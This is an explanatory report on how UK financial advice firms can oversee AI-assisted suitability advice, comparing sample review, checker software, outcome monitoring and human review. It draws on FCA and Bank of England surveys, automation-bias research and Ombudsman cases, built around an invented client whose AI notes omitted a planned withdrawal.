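A sample reviewer receives a selection of files after the clients have had their advice. She decides whether each recommendation was suitable. If one was not, she also decides what the firm should do for the client and whether other files are likely to have the same fault. The record should include how the firm chose the sample, what the reviewer looked at and what the firm did about her findings.

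Most advice firms already check a random sample of files, and Australia's regulator expects this for automated advice. But sampling gives weak protection to the clients whose files are in the pool. Checking 300 of the 1,000 cases at random for 45 minutes each takes 225 hours and catches about eight errors, leaving 22. Exception review takes 150 hours, leaves half as many errors, and finds errors before the clients receive the advice.

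Sample review is better suited to measuring error rates. If 1% of files contain an error, the chance that 299 randomly chosen files are all clean is 0.99^299, or 4.95%. A firm that finds no errors in a random sample of at least 299 files can therefore be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%.

The same calculation shows that a small sample can easily miss faulty cases. At the invented firm, where 3% of cases are faulty, a compliance officer who checks 20 files has a 54% chance of finding no faults. She could report no faults in good faith while 30 clients a year receive unsuitable advice.

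The figure of 299 applies only if the files are selected at random. Many firms instead choose files from new advisers or risky products, which is a sensible way to find errors but does not give an error rate for the whole firm. If the reviewer finds one error in the 299, the firm needs a sample of 473 files with no more than that one error. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only 60%, she needs 498 clean files to support the same conclusion. If she reads only the report and the fact-find, she cannot learn how often the note-taker omits planned withdrawals, however many files she checks.

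Small firms will find these numbers hard to reach. A firm with 1,000 files needs to sample 258 of them, because each file it checks leaves one fewer unchecked. A firm that advises on 60 new cases a year would need to pool about five years' work to reach 299, and its software will have changed several times by then. It can instead test the software on recorded meetings or ask the vendor for results from many firms.

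The 58-year-old has a 30% chance of being in the sample. With a detection rate of 90%, that gives a 27% chance that the firm finds her missing £30,000. If the firm finds it within a few weeks, the correction may cost her little. If the firm checks its files only once a year, her money could have been in a falling fund for months.

### A second AI or fixed rules

A firm can also have software compare every draft with the source records and ask a person to settle the disagreements. The reviewer sees only the points where the draft and the records conflict, ideally with the two passages side by side, then decides which is right and corrects the other. The firm records both versions, the reviewer's decision and the reason for it, and can use this record to improve the tools.

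Mills describes systems in which several specialised AI agents split a task and check one another's work, and some firms told him they already use multi-agent systems internally. He also discusses "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine machine learning with rules or formal logic. These may help a firm show that it has applied the relevant requirements, but they may be harder to build and less flexible. None of this is evidence that these methods work for checking suitability assessments, though the services that already read every advice file are a step towards such checks.

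Fixed rules are the cheaper kind of checker, and a firm can inspect them. A rule that blocked any report without cash for planned withdrawals would let the 58-year-old's report through, because her fact-find lists no withdrawals. Blocking fact-finds with a blank withdrawals field would stop her case only if the note-taker had left the field blank, and software that has to complete a form may well enter "none". The field therefore needs a third option, "not discussed", and the software should have to attach the client's own words to any answer of "none", which nothing the 58-year-old said would support.

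A second AI that compared her report only with her fact-find would find no discrepancies. It could do much better if it also had the transcript, listed the facts in it, and looked for each one in the fact-find. This method improved detection in the tests on clinical notes. The list would probably include the £30,000, which would have no match in the fact-find. The reviewer would need a minute or two to read that passage of the transcript and add the amount.

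If the reviewer still detected 90% of the errors in flagged cases, a checker would have to flag two-thirds of the faulty cases to leave 12 errors, as draft review does. It would take far less reviewing time if it raised few false alarms. If it flagged every mention of money, reviewers would have to dismiss so many alerts that they would start to dismiss valid ones.

The two systems may also make the same mistakes. If the note-taker and the checker use the same underlying model, both may treat a passing remark as unimportant. Mills warns of a similar problem across the financial system, where reliance on similar models could lead many firms to behave alike. Buying the checker from a different vendor helps only if that vendor uses a different model, which a small firm may have trouble finding out.

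The checker also needs oversight. The AI Consortium, a forum where the Bank of England, the FCA and people from industry discuss AI, has worked through a case study on quality assurance. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, its safeguards included a "human in the loop", adversarial testing (deliberately giving the system difficult cases) and documented decisions that an auditor can follow. Members also wanted firms to test the whole system as well as each part, since vendors can update the parts independently. For example, an advice firm might use a note-taker, a drafting tool and a checker from three suppliers. If an update made the note-taker write shorter notes, the checker could start missing things even though it had not changed.

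### Monitoring outcomes, with the power to stop

The person who monitors a system receives figures about many clients and may never open an individual client's file. She decides whether to let the system continue, restrict it or suspend it. The firm should record what it measures, the threshold for action, each alert, and who decided what.

The observer role is at the far end of the autonomy spectrum. Mills thinks AI could let firms monitor activity continuously where they now rely on periodic review and manual sampling. He also says testing before launch is insufficient because a model's performance can deteriorate as products and customers change. The Paypers reports that the FCA wants "continuous, conditional assurance" for AI agents and expects firms to have fallback options. In February, members of the AI Consortium, speaking for themselves and not for the regulators, suggested that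 "predefined circuit breakers" might suit some higher-risk uses, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026).

The outcomes of pension advice appear too late to help the client. The 58-year-old's problem becomes visible when she asks for £30,000 after two years, and even then her request looks like any other change of plan. Complaints are just as slow. A firm that monitored only withdrawals and complaints would learn about a faulty note-taker long after it had advised hundreds of people.

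A firm can detect faults sooner by monitoring the records that the software produces. Suppose 12% of its fact-finds normally list a planned withdrawal within five years, and the figure drops to 4% in the month after an update. Clients' plans are unlikely to have changed that much, so someone should compare some notes with their transcripts. Monitoring would catch a sudden fault, but not one present from the start, because the firm would have taken the low figure as normal.

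Any threshold for a stopping rule is a compromise between suspending a poor tool quickly and not suspending a better one unnecessarily. The firm might compare 50 notes with their transcripts each month and suspend the note-taker if two or more had lost an important fact. If 3% of all notes had this fault, the rule would trigger in 44% of months, so the firm would probably act within a month or two. At 1%, it would still trigger in about 9% of months, roughly once a year. Suspending after a single omission would catch the 3% fault rate sooner, but it would also stop a tool with a 1% rate in about four months out of ten.

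Many financial firms don't seem ready to use this kind of control. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, in which 42% lacked a defined "kill switch" for AI models that cross preset limits and only 19% had real-time monitoring of model drift. Two of the survey's three sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, sell AI systems or tools to govern them. The questions were about credit and risk decisions in banks, but small advice firms are probably no better prepared.

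A small firm has the advantage that stopping a note-taking tool can be as simple as taking notes by hand again. This is harder if the tool is part of the client-record system or if staff are out of the habit of taking notes. The firm also may not control when the software changes. The consortium's February minutes record members' concern that vendors often introduce updates at short notice.

Stopping the software does not help the clients it has already affected, so the firm has to go back through the cases the faulty version handled. It can do this quickly only if each file records which version of the tool produced the note. For the 58-year-old, that search may be the most useful result of the alert, since it could find her £30,000 before she needs it.

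### What firms say they do

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports an October survey in which 80% of the firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 46% of those firms had some agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had some that needed human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The shares overlap because one firm can use agents in several ways.

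Firms were most cautious about decisions that affect customers. No more than 9% expected to use agents within the next year for sensitive work such as approving customer outcomes. More were willing to let agents write to customers. 16% already automated some communications, and 34% either did so or planned to.

These answers show that people still make most of the decisions, but they show less about how. "Decision support" could mean that an adviser compares each draft with the transcript or approves it after a glance. A firm with conditional autonomy might use something close to exception review, or it might require approval for nearly everything.

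Almost all the firms surveyed (94%) had policies, principles or standards covering AI across the business, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) concludes that controls are stronger before deployment than after it. This is a problem for an advice firm that plans to reduce individual checks and rely on monitoring instead, because monitoring appears to be what firms most often lack.

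Bought software is another weak point in oversight. 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did for third-party systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts for the third-party systems that mattered most. Small advice firms buy nearly all their AI, so they are likely to be in the same position, with fewer staff to question the vendor. A contract may entitle the firm to compensation, but the firm still has to ask the vendor how often the note-taker omits a planned withdrawal, or measure it itself.

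The survey is a poor guide to how common these practices are among advisers, especially because ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems reported. But if firms with specialist risk teams monitor their AI only about half the time, a firm of three advisers probably monitors its AI less often.

### Testing the system or checking the case

Some large firms doubt that individual checks can remain the main safeguard. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one for challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers, with FCA and Treasury officials observing. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants thought the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". They also doubted that firms could keep validating models by understanding how inputs lead to outputs, because the models had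 become too complex.

According to the Bank, several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and setting limits on the outcomes of whole AI systems, but they did not propose abandoning individual review. Speaking about agents that act on their own, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum that relying on "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic, Banking Exchange reports.

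Part of their case is about volume, since nobody can approve thousands of trades or payments a day and think about each one. Advisers handle far fewer cases. A typical adviser has 150 clients, and a 45-minute full review of each client's case once a year would take about 113 hours, or three working weeks. That is a significant expense, but a manageable one when each client brings in about £2,000 a year. The volume argument is stronger for cheap, limited-scope advice. If a firm charged £200 for a single recommendation, 45 minutes of a reviewer's time at £60 an hour would take nearly a quarter of the fee.

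The argument for testing is stronger than the argument based on volume. A firm that tests its note-taker on recorded meetings learns how often the tool omits important facts, and can repeat the test after every update. An adviser who reads drafts one at a time learns very little about the tool, particularly if she never sees what it left out. Testing also happens before any client is at risk.

Testing measures how well the system performs overall, but the suitability rules apply to each client. If testing shows that the note-taker omits a planned withdrawal in 1% of meetings, the firm can expect the error to affect about ten of its next 1,000 clients, but it doesn't know which ones. Supporters of testing could reply that the rules require reasonable steps, that human note-takers forget things too, and that a tool with a known 1% failure rate may be safer than an adviser whose rate nobody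 has measured. These points are fair, and they might justify relying on testing alone if firms had no practical way to identify the affected clients.

In AI-assisted advice, the firm can usually check a suitability report against what the client said because it holds the transcript. Suppose a 58-year-old client asks for £30,000 in two years, but her report recommends investing in shares for nine. A trader's AI agent may act faster than anyone could check it, but her report could wait an hour while software or a paraplanner compared it with the transcript. If the firm skipped this check because its tests had gone well, it would have to explain why the recommendation was reasonable when its own records contained her request.

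## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The comparison of oversight designs used invented figures, with serious errors in 3% of AI-assisted cases, a reviewer reading only the draft catching 60% of those errors, and a reviewer with the source records catching 90%. Nobody seems to have measured any of these rates for suitability assessments. The nearest evidence comes from tests of AI on similar tasks, the FCA's checks on advisers' files, and experiments in which people review a machine's answers. This evidence leaves the 3% uncertain and suggests that 90% is optimistic.

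### AI errors on advice tasks

Most published error rates concern consumer chatbots. MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* reports that in September 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 common questions about money, consumer rights and other subjects to six AI tools. TechRound gives scores for five of them, from 55% for Meta AI to 70% for Google's AI search summaries. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The figure was deliberately wrong, since the allowance is £20,000, and ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error, according to Which?

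Those tools are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to the software advisers use now. The ISA answers are more relevant because the 58-year-old's software went wrong in a similar way, by building a sensible recommendation on a faulty record.

*One Size Fits None* found that portfolios from language models mostly follow the client's stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo gave four GPT models the profiles of 1,000 fictional clients, asked each model to build portfolios from a menu of 20 products, and worked out which facts about a client best predicted the portfolio. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four, drew on a wider range of facts. A reviewer would struggle to notice a model's reliance on risk tolerance, because each recommendation can look coherent on its own and the pattern appears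 only across many clients.

Relying so heavily on one answer is risky because people do not answer the risk question consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households about risk in 2007 and 2009. In 2009, 41% chose a different answer. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven recent models, once with each answer, and kept every other fact the same. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by about four points at most.

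A swing of that size would move between £57,600 and £84,000 of the 58-year-old's £240,000 into or out of shares because she ticked the neighbouring box. Her reviewer would see only the draft based on the answer she gave, and nothing in it would look wrong. Some households had probably changed their minds for good reason, since the financial crisis fell between the two interviews, but the swings were about as large in a smaller group retested after six months with no crisis. The paper does not claim that the models advise worse than people.

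Bakshi and colleagues also tried to steady the advice by warning the models that the risk answer was unreliable. Most became steadier, but they also raised the average share of stocks they recommended to clients who had refused to take any risk from 4% to 22%. A clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, the client explained that she had picked the wrong statement, and the unwanted movement in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still followed a change of mind that the client confirmed. Real clients give vaguer replies than scripted ones, so a firm should expect a smaller gain. The result still favours a reviewer who can ask the client, such as the adviser, over an outside compliance consultant, who usually has only the file.

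Average scores also don't show how large the errors are. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading model with human experts on a data analysis task and found that the experts did better on average and their results varied less. An advice firm has reason to record the size of each error, because a simple count would treat a misspelt fund name and a missing £30,000 as equal.

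There seem to be no independent error rates for AI meeting notes and suitability reports. Aveni reports that its own model, trained on invented client conversations, beat GPT-4o on most of the income, spending and asset fields in a fact-find. But GPT-4o is an old model, and the comparison does not show how often Aveni's model is wrong, which a firm needs to know when deciding how much to check.

In a rough parallel from public funding, *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 AI checks on 200 applications. On average, 76% needed no human intervention, because the AI was right or had made a mistake that anyone would recognise, such as a misplaced digit. The other 24% needed a person. Reviewers cannot easily tell a correct result from a subtly wrong one, so they may have to look at far more than 24% of the results to find those that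 need intervention.

### Advisers' errors without AI

AI-assisted advice can contain some errors and still be better than what clients got before. The FCA's *Assessing Suitability Review* (2017) has the best estimate of how often advisers went wrong without AI. It covered 1,142 pieces of pension and investment advice given in 2015 by 656 firms, chosen at random within size bands. The FCA judged 93.1% suitable and 4.3% unsuitable (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 6.0%). In a further 2.5%, the file held too little information to tell, which the FCA also treats as a breach. Most problems concerned risk profiling or moving clients from one product to another.

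Two later FCA reviews had much worse figures, but they covered harder advice and the FCA did not pick the files at random. *Defined Benefit (DB) transfers* (2020) covers firms the FCA suspected of giving unsuitable advice on leaving final-salary pensions. In March 2024 the FCA reported on retirement income advice at 24 firms and warned that its file results were not representative of the market.

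| Advice reviewed | Published | Files assessed | Suitable | Unsuitable, or of concern | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and investments, 2015 | May 2017 | 1,142 | 93.1% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| Final-salary transfers, mostly 2015 to 2019 | June 2020 | 377 | 55% | 17% | 28% |
| Retirement income, 2022 | March 2024 | 67 | 67% | 11% | 22% |

The FCA planned to repeat the 2017 exercise in 2019 but does not appear to have published a later rate for the whole sector. The law firm CMS (2025) reports that the largest advice firms had delivered about 83% of the suitability reviews they owed to clients, a widely reported figure from February 2025. That figure does not measure whether the advice in those reviews was good.

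The 2015 benchmark is better than none, but it probably understates omissions, because the FCA's reviewers judged advice from the file. If an adviser forgot to write down a planned withdrawal, the file could look complete and the advice suitable, as it would for the 58-year-old. A firm that checked its AI notes against recordings and found omissions in 3% of them could not conclude from the 4.3% that its software was safer than its advisers, because nobody checked the advisers' notes behind that figure against recordings.

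The 2024 review also contains the closest thing to direct evidence about reviewers in UK advice firms. The FCA found that the firms' own quality checks had failed to identify missing information or possible problems with suitability. At one firm, two-thirds of the requested files were inaccurate even though they had been through its checks. Some recorded annuity advice as drawdown (keeping the pension invested and taking an income from it), and others had never had the check that the register showed. No AI was involved and the FCA did not calculate a detection rate, but the finding is discouraging for any firm that plans to rely on its existing file checks to catch a new kind of error.

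Pension transfers are the one area where the rules require a qualified specialist to give or check the advice, and they have the worst record. The FCA's *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) estimates that 46% of the advice given to the roughly 7,700 members who left that scheme after its 2017 restructuring was unsuitable. The errors were not hard to see. The FCA was also trying to remove conflicts of interest from how firms charged for transfer advice, so some of the people approving these cases probably had reasons not to look too closely. Experiments on attention do not measure the effect of such incentives, and a firm that pays its reviewers per completed case would recreate them.

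Advisers and AI models also make different errors. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison in which 190 professional advisers and nine language models chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most versions of the AI were more cautious than the advisers and responded less to differences between clients. The advisers showed signs of projecting their own investment preferences onto clients, especially when they recommended higher-risk portfolios. The researchers favour an AI draft that a professional can override. But if an adviser who likes shares moves every cautious draft towards shares, some of her clients will end up with worse advice than the software proposed, even though the firm's records will make her look like an active, independent reviewer.

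### How well people notice a wrong answer

Psychologists studied over-reliance on machines in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error they distinguish. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice from the machine, as when an adviser accepts a fund that is too risky for her client. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The 58-year-old's adviser makes this second kind of error, since nothing prompts her to think about withdrawals.

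*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributed both kinds of failure to how people divide their attention. The review found that experts as well as novices watch a machine less closely when other work competes for their attention, and that instructing them to be careful did not prevent this. This evidence is older and comes from cockpits and control rooms, but the description fits an adviser approving reports between meetings.

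Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

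This result is relevant to the 90% assumed for full review because the radiologists had the source record in front of them. They could have ignored the suggestion and read the scan, but even the most experienced mostly failed to. Unlike the radiologists in the experiment, advisers have real clients and are liable for mistakes. Liability may make them more careful, though many hospital studies have found automation bias among practising doctors, who are liable too. Advisers may also remember a client mentioning £30,000, whereas the radiologists had never met the patient. But an adviser's source record is an hour of conversation in which the important sentence could be anywhere, while a scan is a single image.

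*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour), the standard summary of research on human and AI teamwork, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more benefit. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

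Most of those experiments used older systems, but the last finding is still useful for advice, because whether the software or the adviser is better depends on the step. Software may well be better at comparing the charges on forty funds, and an adviser's changes there could do harm. The adviser is better placed to know what the client said if the note-taker missed it. To get value from its reviewers, a firm should ask them to look for such omissions rather than give them a general instruction to approve the report.

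Later work with a real bank was more encouraging. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a large German savings bank that was introducing investments in personal loans. Bankers saw advice from a machine-learning model and had the final say. They changed the advice significantly without lowering its average quality, though going by the published summary, they did not raise it either. The bankers were judging loans, so the experiment shows little about whether a reviewer would notice that a recommendation does not suit a particular client's circumstances.

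The researchers then randomly gave the bank's customers advice from either the model alone or the model and a banker. Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker had taken part, particularly for riskier investments. They followed it just as closely when the researchers labelled it as coming from a human and left out the AI. Yang and colleagues attribute this mostly to emotional trust in a person, and found no evidence that customers were responding to better content. Customers gained from this trust because the advice was good, but the same trust would harm them if the advice were faulty. A client who might have questioned a computer's suggestion to keep £240,000 in shares is less likely to question her adviser's, so a careless approval can be worse than no approval.

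### Whether explanations help

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. Vendors often present explanations as the answer to over-reliance, arguing that reviewers can judge the software's reasons if they see them. However, a fluent paragraph on why shares suit a nine-year horizon makes the draft more persuasive without helping the reviewer notice the missing withdrawal.

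The FCA tested how well people catch algorithmic errors in an online experiment with 8,860 UK adults, reported in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). Each participant saw five fictional credit applications that an algorithm had helped to decide. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision, earned money for correct answers, and knew that the algorithm could be wrong. Some errors came from incorrect data and others from flaws in the algorithm's logic. The researchers randomly gave participants one of four kinds of explanation.

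On average, a plain overview of all the data available to the algorithm worked best. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant about the applicant, but it made them worse at spotting incorrect data. People who received more detail about the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident in their ability to judge its decisions, but were worse at judging them. Belton and colleagues suggest that the extra information may give people more to search through, and that explaining the rules may lead people to check that the algorithm followed them without asking whether the rules make sense.

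The participants were members of the public looking at a simple credit algorithm, so an adviser would probably do better overall. The same problem could still affect full review. A reviewer given the transcript, the fact-find, the questionnaire and a reasoned draft has everything she needs to find the missing £30,000, but she also has a lot to read that agrees with the draft. The confidence result also suggests that asking reviewers whether the checks are working is a poor way for the firm's managers to find out, because reviewers may feel surer when they are doing worse.

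### What makes reviewers better

The evidence on explanations suggests keeping each check small. Comparing two short passages is much easier than searching 9,000 words for a discrepancy, which is a reason to have software match the transcript to the fact-find and show the reviewer only the gaps. She still relies on the software to list the £30,000, so she should sometimes go back to a full recording.

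Automated checks can add to human ones but cannot simply replace them. Ahmed, Almond and colleagues (2025), in *Money Talks*, had two older GPT models write plain definitions of financial terms. FCA staff gave over 90% of the answers four or five marks out of five. The researchers also used formulas to score the answers for readability and closeness in meaning to the original. These scores had very little correlation with the staff's marks. Defining terms is much easier than assessing suitability, but a firm should still expect its checking software to miss things that a person would catch, and people to miss things that the software would catch.

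Reviewers also do better when they form a view before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* reports that such techniques, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, reduce over-reliance in experiments. An adviser could take two minutes after a meeting to write down when the client will need money, how much, and roughly what she expects to recommend, before opening the AI draft. For the 58-year-old, the note would read "£30,000 in two years, rest until 67", and the draft would contradict it. This technique suits advice unusually well when the reviewer was at the meeting. It would help a paraplanner or compliance officer much less, because they can form a view only from the records.

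A firm can measure its reviewers by planting errors, much as Which? did with the ISA question. It would copy completed cases, add a known fault to each, mix them with live drafts and count how many faults the reviewers catch. The faults have to resemble the ones that worry the firm. Changing a fund charge tests whether reviewers read the draft, while deleting a planned withdrawal from the fact-find tests whether they go back to the client's words. Buckley's trade press opinion piece, *How not to fall for the AI plausibility trap*, suggests a similar stress test for the drafting software, using a client with a low capacity for loss who wants to preserve capital over three years. The same case would also be a good test for reviewers.

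A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. That range rules out 90%, so the result would not support telling a supervisor that the firm's reviewers catch nearly everything. The firm must also ensure that no planted case can reach a client.

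There is less evidence for limits on review volume. Over-reliance on AI grows when other tasks compete for attention, and Mills names workload among the things that weaken oversight, but no experiment has shown how many suitability reports an adviser can review properly in a day. A firm could find its own limit by recording when each planted error reached the reviewer and whether she caught it. If she catches most of them before lunch but few at the end of a day of twelve reviews, she is reviewing too many. Without that information, a sensible cap would leave time to check the source records. At 45 minutes per review, that means perhaps five a day alongside other work.

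### Better models and rarer errors

Models are improving quickly, and many firms will ask whether human review is still worthwhile once errors become rare. Some evidence supports their doubts. In Ross and Lo's tests, GPT-5.4 used more of each client's circumstances than its predecessors did, and in the King's study one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations. If models keep improving while reviewers do not, reviewers' changes may eventually do more harm than good.

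Rarer errors are harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Good software can have a similar effect on professionals. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-performing AI trusted it too much, paid less attention and screened CVs less well.

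The two effects work against each other, and the invented firm with 1,000 cases shows how they might combine. Draft review catches 18 of its 30 errors and leaves 12. Suppose a better model produces only three faulty drafts a year, and reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch 30% of them instead of 60%. About two errors would reach clients, who would be far better off. But the firm would still spend 333 hours a year on review, and would catch only about one error. At £60 an hour, that is roughly £22,000 per error caught, up from about £1,100. If a typical error costs a client £7,500, reviewing every draft would then cost more than it saves.

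So the objection is a good argument against reading every draft, but only if the firm knows that its error rate has fallen. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, the firm would need to check nearly 1,000 randomly chosen cases against the recordings and find no errors. It can't rely on an impression that the software has been fine lately, because reviewers who miss rare errors will report that there are none.

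The errors that remain as models improve may also be harder to find than the calculation allows for. A better model is less likely to get a charge wrong or contradict itself, but a reader of the draft would have caught those errors. Even after several generations of improvement, the note-taker can still leave out a need that the client mentioned in passing, and the draft will show no sign of the omission. A firm with good software might therefore stop paying people to read well-written reports but keep the targeted comparison with the client's own words, which takes a few minutes per case. Planted errors would also help reviewers stay in practice. At an error rate of 0.3%, an adviser who reviews 150 cases a year would meet a genuine error about once every two years, so one planted case a month would give her nearly all her practice at finding errors.

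## How oversight is judged after a complaint or investigation

Because there is no standard for how much oversight is enough, even a firm that chooses its checks carefully and measures how well they work learns whether they were sufficient only after a complaint or investigation. A client may complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, or the FCA may examine the firm's files or pursue the senior manager responsible for advice. The Ombudsman and the FCA's file reviewers mostly consider whether the advice was suitable, while a case against a senior manager depends on whether they did enough to prevent the breach.

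No published Ombudsman decision or FCA enforcement case appears to concern AI-assisted advice, so predictions about how it will be judged have to rely on cases about ordinary advice. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review in February that it was receiving "very few complaints about a firm's use of AI". The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, writing after a parliamentary report on AI in January 2026, describes past enforcement against senior managers as mainly from a pre-AI era. It is unclear whether the insurers that cover advisers against claims have written terms on AI, so a firm should ask its own insurer.

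### When a client complains

A client complains to the firm first, and the firm normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is still unhappy, she can go to the Ombudsman for free. An investigator gives a view, either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision, and that decision binds the firm if the client accepts it. The Ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking into account the law, the FCA's rules and guidance, and good industry practice at the time. The Complaints Commissioner (2025), who handles complaints about the FCA, has pointed out that the FCA cannot tell the Ombudsman when to award compensation. A firm could therefore have to pay compensation even if the FCA was content with its oversight.

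Of 1,459 new complaints about advisers in 2023/24, 892 were about mis-selling or suitability, according to IFA Magazine's *Oxford Risk analysis reveals advice suitability makes up 61% of new financial* (2025). Oxford Risk sells technology to advisers, but the figures come from the Ombudsman's data. In a typical case, reported by Nazir in *Financial Ombudsman rules against M&G Wealth Advice in mis-selling complaint*, a retired couple invested about £95,000 on an adviser's recommendation in 2021 and lost £12,000. The Ombudsman found the advice unsuitable for their circumstances and risk tolerance, and told M&G to compensate them.

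The closest outcome on automation concerns a man who was refused a credit card and blamed banks for using "bots" that were not fit for purpose. The Ombudsman rejected his complaint because the bank had assessed him fairly and he had not met its lending criteria (Complaints Commissioner, 2024). A lending decision is very different from pension advice, and one case proves little, but it suggests that the Ombudsman will care less about whether software made a decision than about whether the decision was fair. If so, a client who received unsuitable advice has a good complaint whether or not a person reviewed the advice.

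A careful firm could argue that it took the reasonable steps COBS requires and was unlucky. The Ombudsman can weigh this, but it considers more than whether the firm broke a rule, and it may well decide that the firm should bear the loss. The argument would be weak in the 58-year-old's case, because her request for £30,000 is on the firm's own recording. It would be much stronger if the adviser had asked about withdrawals and she had said she planned none.

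Redress usually aims to put clients where suitable advice would have left them, so the 58-year-old could expect roughly £7,500 after the fall in her fund. If the fund had risen by a fifth instead, she would have had £258,000 after the withdrawal with everything in shares, against £252,000 if the adviser had set the cash aside. She would have had no investment loss to claim, though the adviser's review would have been just as poor. A firm that has had no complaints during a long rise in markets therefore knows very little about how good its reviews are.

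The most important records in a complaint are the earliest account of what the client said, the report as the client received it, and a dated note of why the firm recommended what it did. Proof that the adviser spent 45 minutes on her review helps little if she reached the wrong answer. A note of her reasons could be decisive. If she had asked about the £30,000 and the client had said an inheritance would now cover it, two lines in the file would explain why the report leaves it out.

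Financial Ombudsman Service cases show how a firm's records are used after a complaint. In *DRN 5762581*, an investigator took into account that the adviser had recognised a client as potentially vulnerable and offered to have someone else present, which the client declined. An AI summary that dropped that exchange would have weakened the firm's position. In *DRN-5583059*, a couple complained that they had received no suitability letter when they took the advice, and that the copy the firm sent after they complained was inaccurate. Software that stores every version of a report with its date would help settle such disputes.

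Missing records do not always count against the firm. *FOS sides with Ludlow WM after client's professional representative made 'poor submissions'* (Baxter) describes a complaint about an old pension plan in which the firm said it had no record of giving any advice. The complaint failed for lack of evidence. A firm that uses AI to write up every meeting is unlikely to be believed if it says the same.

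### When the FCA reads the files

The FCA can also ask for a firm's files even if no client has complained. Its reviewers judge each recommendation against the suitability rules, using what the firm knew about the client when it gave the advice, so later market movements do not change their judgement. In its 2017 review of the sector, the FCA rated each file suitable, unsuitable or unclear.

"Unclear" means that the file lacks material information the reviewer needs to reach a decision. A missing retirement date would count, but a missing middle name would not. A material gap is a breach in its own right. The firm may have known the missing fact, but it will have trouble proving that if nobody wrote it down.

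The same advice to the 58-year-old could receive any of the three ratings, depending on the firm's records. If the fact-find says "none" under planned withdrawals and the AI note is the only other record, a reviewer would probably rate the advice suitable. If the field says "not discussed", the reviewer could not tell whether she needed cash and would rate it unclear. If the transcript is on file and the reviewer reads it, they would rate the advice unsuitable.

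This gives firms an awkward incentive to delete recordings as soon as the AI has written its notes, since a firm that does so may do better in a file review than one that keeps them. Firms can even cite data protection law, which says they should not keep personal data for longer than they need it. But a firm that deletes its recordings loses its best defence against a client who claims to have asked for something she never mentioned, and it can no longer check its note-taker's old work when it discovers a fault. Keeping the transcript for as long as the rest of the advice file seems better.

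FCA rules require firms to keep suitability records indefinitely for pension transfers, for at least five years for personal pensions, and for at least three years for most other advice, or five where the business falls under MiFID. The rules do not list AI drafts, transcripts or reviewers' corrections, so a firm has to decide whether these belong with its suitability records. There is a strong case for including a transcript if software built the fact-find from it.

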